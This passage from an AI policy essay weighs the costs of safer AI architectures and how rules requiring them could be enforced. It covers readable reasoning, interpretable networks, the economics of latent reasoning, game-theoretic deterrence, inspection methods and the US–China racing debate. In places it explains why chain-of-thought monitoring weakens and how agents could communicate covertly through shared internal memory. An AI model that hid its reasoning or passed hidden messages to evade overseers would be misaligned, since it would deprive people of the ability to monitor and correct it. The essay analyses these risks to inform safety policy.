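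Howard's distinction between development and use has also become harder to maintain. In reinforcement learning, a model acts while developers are still training it, sometimes with access to real software. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and no customer had deployed them. Howard could count such tests as use, but regulators would then have to supervise much of what happens inside AI companies, which is close to regulating development.

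Liability for use also depends on finding out what went wrong. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability. If an agent ruins a business, for example, a court may want to know whether it misunderstood its instructions, followed a user's harmful request or pursued some other goal. A readable record of its reasoning, even an incomplete one, could help answer this.

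A government could require readable reasoning only for certain high-risk uses, such as running a power grid or approving medical treatment. This would leave developers free to experiment with other architectures, and a hospital could write the requirement into its contract. But the rule would miss the use that worries Hubinger, a company putting a new model to work on its own systems. To cover that, the list of high-risk uses would have to include AI research inside the companies that build the models.

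## What restrictions cost and whether they would hold under competition

A company that adopts a safer design may lose capability, money or time. It loses capability if the new design does worse than the old one with the same computing power, money if it has to train a new system when it already owns one that works, and time while its researchers learn to build the new one. The term "safety cost" covers all three losses, but they need different remedies. A government could pay for the training, for example, but customers would still prefer a rival's system if it worked better. A delay matters far more if only one company accepts it than if they all do.

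### What readable networks cost

The clearest measurements come from networks designed so that people can follow how they work. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then connects to only a few others, so a person can trace how the model does a task. One model needed nine connections to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detected the opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a later layer copied that information to the end of the string. On 20 simple tasks, the part of the network that performed the task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary transformer that predicted code equally well.

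These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year, as the MIRI draft agreement assumes, these models would lag ordinary ones by four to six years. The lag would persist as long as ordinary models kept improving at the same rate. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier, and they had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the same two problems.

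Limiting how many neurons are active may add much less overhead than removing connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer model in which only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. They had a language model describe what a neuron responded to, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for chance. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one, which had 1,024. Mixture-of-experts models already add this much width without a proportional increase in computing, which is encouraging. But Korznikov and colleagues trained their models only on short children's stories, and nobody knows whether the overhead would stay this low for a model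 that can write software.

The largest test is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Just before it outputs each word, the model expresses its internal state as a sum of concepts, some from a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts and the rest unlabelled. A user can see which labelled concepts made a word more likely and strengthen or weaken any of them. The extra parts make up 4% of the model's parameters and would be less than 1% of a frontier model's. Steerling scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

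That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability, because the models differ in other ways. A better test comes from smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the concept layer, using amounts of computation that varied a thousandfold. They found a small penalty that stayed the same at every scale. Steerling itself took less than a two-hundredth of the estimated computation for GPT-4, so the finding would have to hold at a much larger scale to apply to models like GPT-4.

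Steerling needs less extra compute, but it may also reveal less about the model. Its concepts come after most of the transformer's computation, so they show what the model is about to express but not how it got there. A plan that formed in the lower layers and didn't affect the next few words might not show up in the concepts. Gao and colleagues' models, the ones that need 100 times as much compute, let people trace the computation itself, which is closer to what a safety case needs.

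### What a company gains by dropping text

A rule that requires readable reasoning makes a company give up whatever it could have gained from latent reasoning. Until recently, published methods for latent reasoning offered little gain. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that these methods matched written reasoning in very small models but did worse in models with more than a billion parameters, and that the gap grew with size.

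Fan and colleagues closed most of the gap between latent and written reasoning at three billion parameters with a system called LOTUS. It runs the same layers several times over a set of hidden positions, and is trained so that each position predicts the matching word of a written solution. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LOTUS came within one percentage point of the same model reasoning in text. It finished the thinking stage 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning in bare equations and 6.9 times as fast as written reasoning in sentences. At this scale, a ban on latent reasoning would have made the model slower but no less accurate. A company could use the saved time for longer reasoning, so the speed might make a larger model more capable.

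LOTUS's hidden steps are also fairly easy to read, because its training ties them to written ones. A company could in principle get the speed without giving up all the readability. But the method needs written solutions to copy, and a company that wanted its model to discover new ways of reasoning might well drop that part of the training.

Outsiders don't know how much latent reasoning would help frontier models. In September 2026, *What is neuralese?* reported that no publicly available model was known to use it and that nobody had really demonstrated its theoretical benefits. Meanwhile, keeping models' reasoning in text may be becoming less useful for monitoring them. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that OpenAI's models get better at reasoning without text as their basic ability to predict text improves,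 and that some changes in architecture also help. They expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models scale.

### Who would pay for Scientist AI

Bengio says his design need not cost more than today's, because developers could keep almost all their existing techniques and data and mainly change the training objective and the format of the data. LawZero had raised about $35 million when Wiblin interviewed him in April 2026, and it would need billions to train a frontier-scale model. That is consistent with Bengio's claim, since today's designs also cost billions to train from scratch at that scale, but a company that already has a frontier model would have to pay for a second. His claim also holds only if contextualization, the rewriting of the training data, is cheap, and LawZero has not yet published a method for it.

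LawZero's finances have improved since then. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing parts of the system. In September, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany, some of it for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada, as Soltys (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. This funding is at most about a tenth of the price of a frontier-scale model. In an October open letter, Bengio (2026) wrote that LawZero had a plan to secure billions more.

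Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it might be more capable as well as safer. Bengio answered that they didn't really understand the idea, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also blamed competition, which keeps them focused on small improvements to their current approach. He thought they had the money to try something else but couldn't spare the people or the attention. Wiblin suggested that a leading company would fall behind if it moved a fifth of its staff to a project that failed, so a company that was already losing might be more willing to take the risk. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named such a company.

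Competition convincingly explains the companies' lack of interest whether or not the design works, so the lack of interest is only weak evidence against the design. LawZero published the mathematics for the Predictor in July. If no company has tried the design a year or two after that, it will be harder to argue that companies misunderstood it because there was no paper.

Critics also say that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier systems are improving so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio replied that he couldn't accept even a 1% chance that everyone dies, and that it would be foolish to spend all the available money on patching current systems. That is a good reason to fund LawZero, but it doesn't address the timing. The guardrail is a partial answer, because it could check other companies' agents well before a full Scientist AI was ready. In his October letter,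 Bengio wrote that LawZero lacks time and people, and he urged researchers who prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. For a full-scale version to arrive before somebody else's AGI, the other companies may have to wait for it.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each decide whether to restrict themselves to a safer but more costly design. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's:

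| | B restricts | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A doesn't** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restricts, A gets 3 by restricting and 4 otherwise. If B doesn't restrict, A gets 0 by restricting and 1 otherwise. A therefore gains 1 by ignoring the rule, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 1, when they would have had 3 if both had restricted. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Bengio thinks leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

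A penalty can change the result. If an inspector catches a developer breaking the rule with probability *d*, and the penalty is *F*, then breaking the rule yields 4 − *dF* or 1 − *dF*. Restricting becomes the better choice, whatever the rival does, once

*dF* > 1.

To deter a developer who gains 1 by breaking the rule, the penalty must be more than 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and more than 10 if it is 10%. The gain depends on the safety cost. If researchers found a cheaper safe design that reduced the gain to 0.1, a tenth of the expected penalty would be enough. Cheaper safe designs therefore make a rule easier to enforce, even if they are no safer.

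*F* is close to zero for the Frontier Model Forum's advice to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought, because a company that ignores the advice risks only embarrassment.

Developers who meet repeatedly can punish each other. Suppose each restricts until the other breaks the rule and never restricts again after that. Breaking the rule brings 4 once and then 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If the chance of another round is always *p*, restricting pays when

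3 / (1 − *p*) > 4 + *p* / (1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above one third. That is a low bar for most industries. But a developer who thinks the first AGI will settle the contest for good has no later rounds to worry about.

The table also leaves out a catastrophe that would hurt both developers. Suppose the expected loss to each is 3 if either builds the dangerous design, and a second dangerous system adds nothing to that loss. A developer that breaks the rule alone now gets 4 − 3 = 1, which is worse than the 3 it gets if both restrict. But if its rival breaks the rule, it gets −3 by restricting and −2 by breaking the rule too. Each developer therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. In this version, the developers need reliable information about each other more than they need fines.

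If instead each dangerous system added its own loss of 3, each developer would do better by restricting whatever its rival did, and the rule would need no enforcement. But all this depends on what the developers believe. A company that is confident in its own safety methods will estimate the loss at near zero, so it will see the same payoffs as in the original table.

### How a rival would check the design

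The chance of detection depends on the method of checking:

| Method | What it could reveal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting code and weights | Layers, loops and memory, and so the opaque serial depth | The company shows inspectors one model and runs another |
| Interviewing employees | Which designs the company is building and using | Employees lie, or only a few of them know |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Projects the company has hidden | Employees are loyal or afraid |
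| Checking hardware records | How much computing the company used, and when | Safe and dangerous designs can use the same amount |

Inspecting code and weights gives the most direct evidence about a model's layers, but companies will be reluctant to show their designs to anyone who might pass them to a rival. Redwood Research thinks the employee interviews it proposes could be enough without inspection, if employees also had a way to report false depth figures to the outside evaluator.

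The value of such a channel depends on how many people know the secret. If 50 employees know about a forbidden design and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 64%,

and a penalty of 1.6 would be enough to deter the company in the original game. If only ten know, the chance falls to 18% and the penalty has to be about 5.5. Real employees are not independent, because they share the same stock options and the same fear of losing their jobs. Someone inside a secret government programme would risk far more than a job, so this method should work better between companies than between hostile states.

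Rules about a whole design are harder to check than rules about layers. Breaking Bengio's rule of consequence invariance, for example, might leave no visible trace in the finished weights, so an inspector would need training records and a way to confirm that they were complete. Even a rule about depth could miss hidden communication between agents. Redwood warns that agents could communicate this way by sharing parts of their internal memory, with only a small increase in depth.

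Computing power is much easier to monitor than architecture, because a big training run leaves physical evidence even if every employee keeps quiet. A company may need only a few lines of code to change an architecture on chips it already has permission to use.

Hardware records might still hint at a model's design. A network that runs its layers many times before producing each word uses more computing per word, so an inspector who knew a model's size and how much text it had produced could check whether the hardware had done more computing than that text should require. Companies' efficiency varies too much for this to catch a model that runs its layers twice, but it might catch one that runs them a hundred times.

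### Whether any country gains by racing

Tegmark argues that countries have a selfish reason to restrict AGI. In *The Hopium Wars*, he criticises a strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the "entente". A coalition of democracies would develop powerful AI quickly, slow its adversaries by denying them chips, and use the resulting military advantage to protect itself. It would also offer to share AI's benefits with countries that sided with it.

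Tegmark replies that this would start a "suicide race". An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he thinks both sides would lose this one if either built AGI, because people are closer to building it than to controlling it. He wants each country to develop controllable tools as fast as it can and to approve AGI only with quantitative safety guarantees. Countries already set such standards for their own benefit, such as the requirement that jet engines have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Having to wait for approval would give companies a strong incentive to work out how to control AGI, and the United States and China could later press other countries to adopt the same standards.

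The best reply to Tegmark accepts that AGI might escape control and points out that one country can't remove the danger by stopping. These invented figures compare some possible outcomes, assuming that the two countries are equally likely to win if both race:

| Situation | US controls AGI | China controls AGI | Nobody controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race; 25% risk of losing control | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
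| Only China continues; same risk | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Only China continues, more carefully; 10% risk | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Both race; 95% risk of losing control | 2.5% | 2.5% | 95% |

If the risk of catastrophe stays at 25% after the United States stops, the country gains no safety and gives up any chance of winning. If China slows down once it has no rival, the United States must weigh a smaller risk of catastrophe against a larger risk of Chinese dominance. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thinks the real disagreement is over this trade-off. The commenter puts Amodei's estimate of the risk of catastrophe at 5–25%, and suspects Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism more likely than not unless somebody acts to prevent it. Someone with those beliefs could reasonably want to race.

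Tegmark's estimate is closer to the last row, where it hardly matters who wins. Even there, stopping alone helps a country only if its own programme adds to the danger, whereas stopping together helps greatly. His argument therefore supports an agreement much more strongly than it supports each country acting alone. Another commenter similarly wrote that the winning move is "agreement", rather than "not to play" as Tegmark had written, but added that treaties on nuclear weapons and the climate had done badly.

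Bengio's letter describes one such failure. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but within a year the plan had failed because neither side would leave the race first. Bengio rejects the argument for racing China because he thinks neither country is ready to build AI safely. Under the treaty he outlined to Wiblin, members would promise to build advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate one another. A country that trusted those promises would have less to fear from coming second. But a country that secretly built an AGI it could control might become too powerful for the others to punish, so they would have to catch it before it finished.
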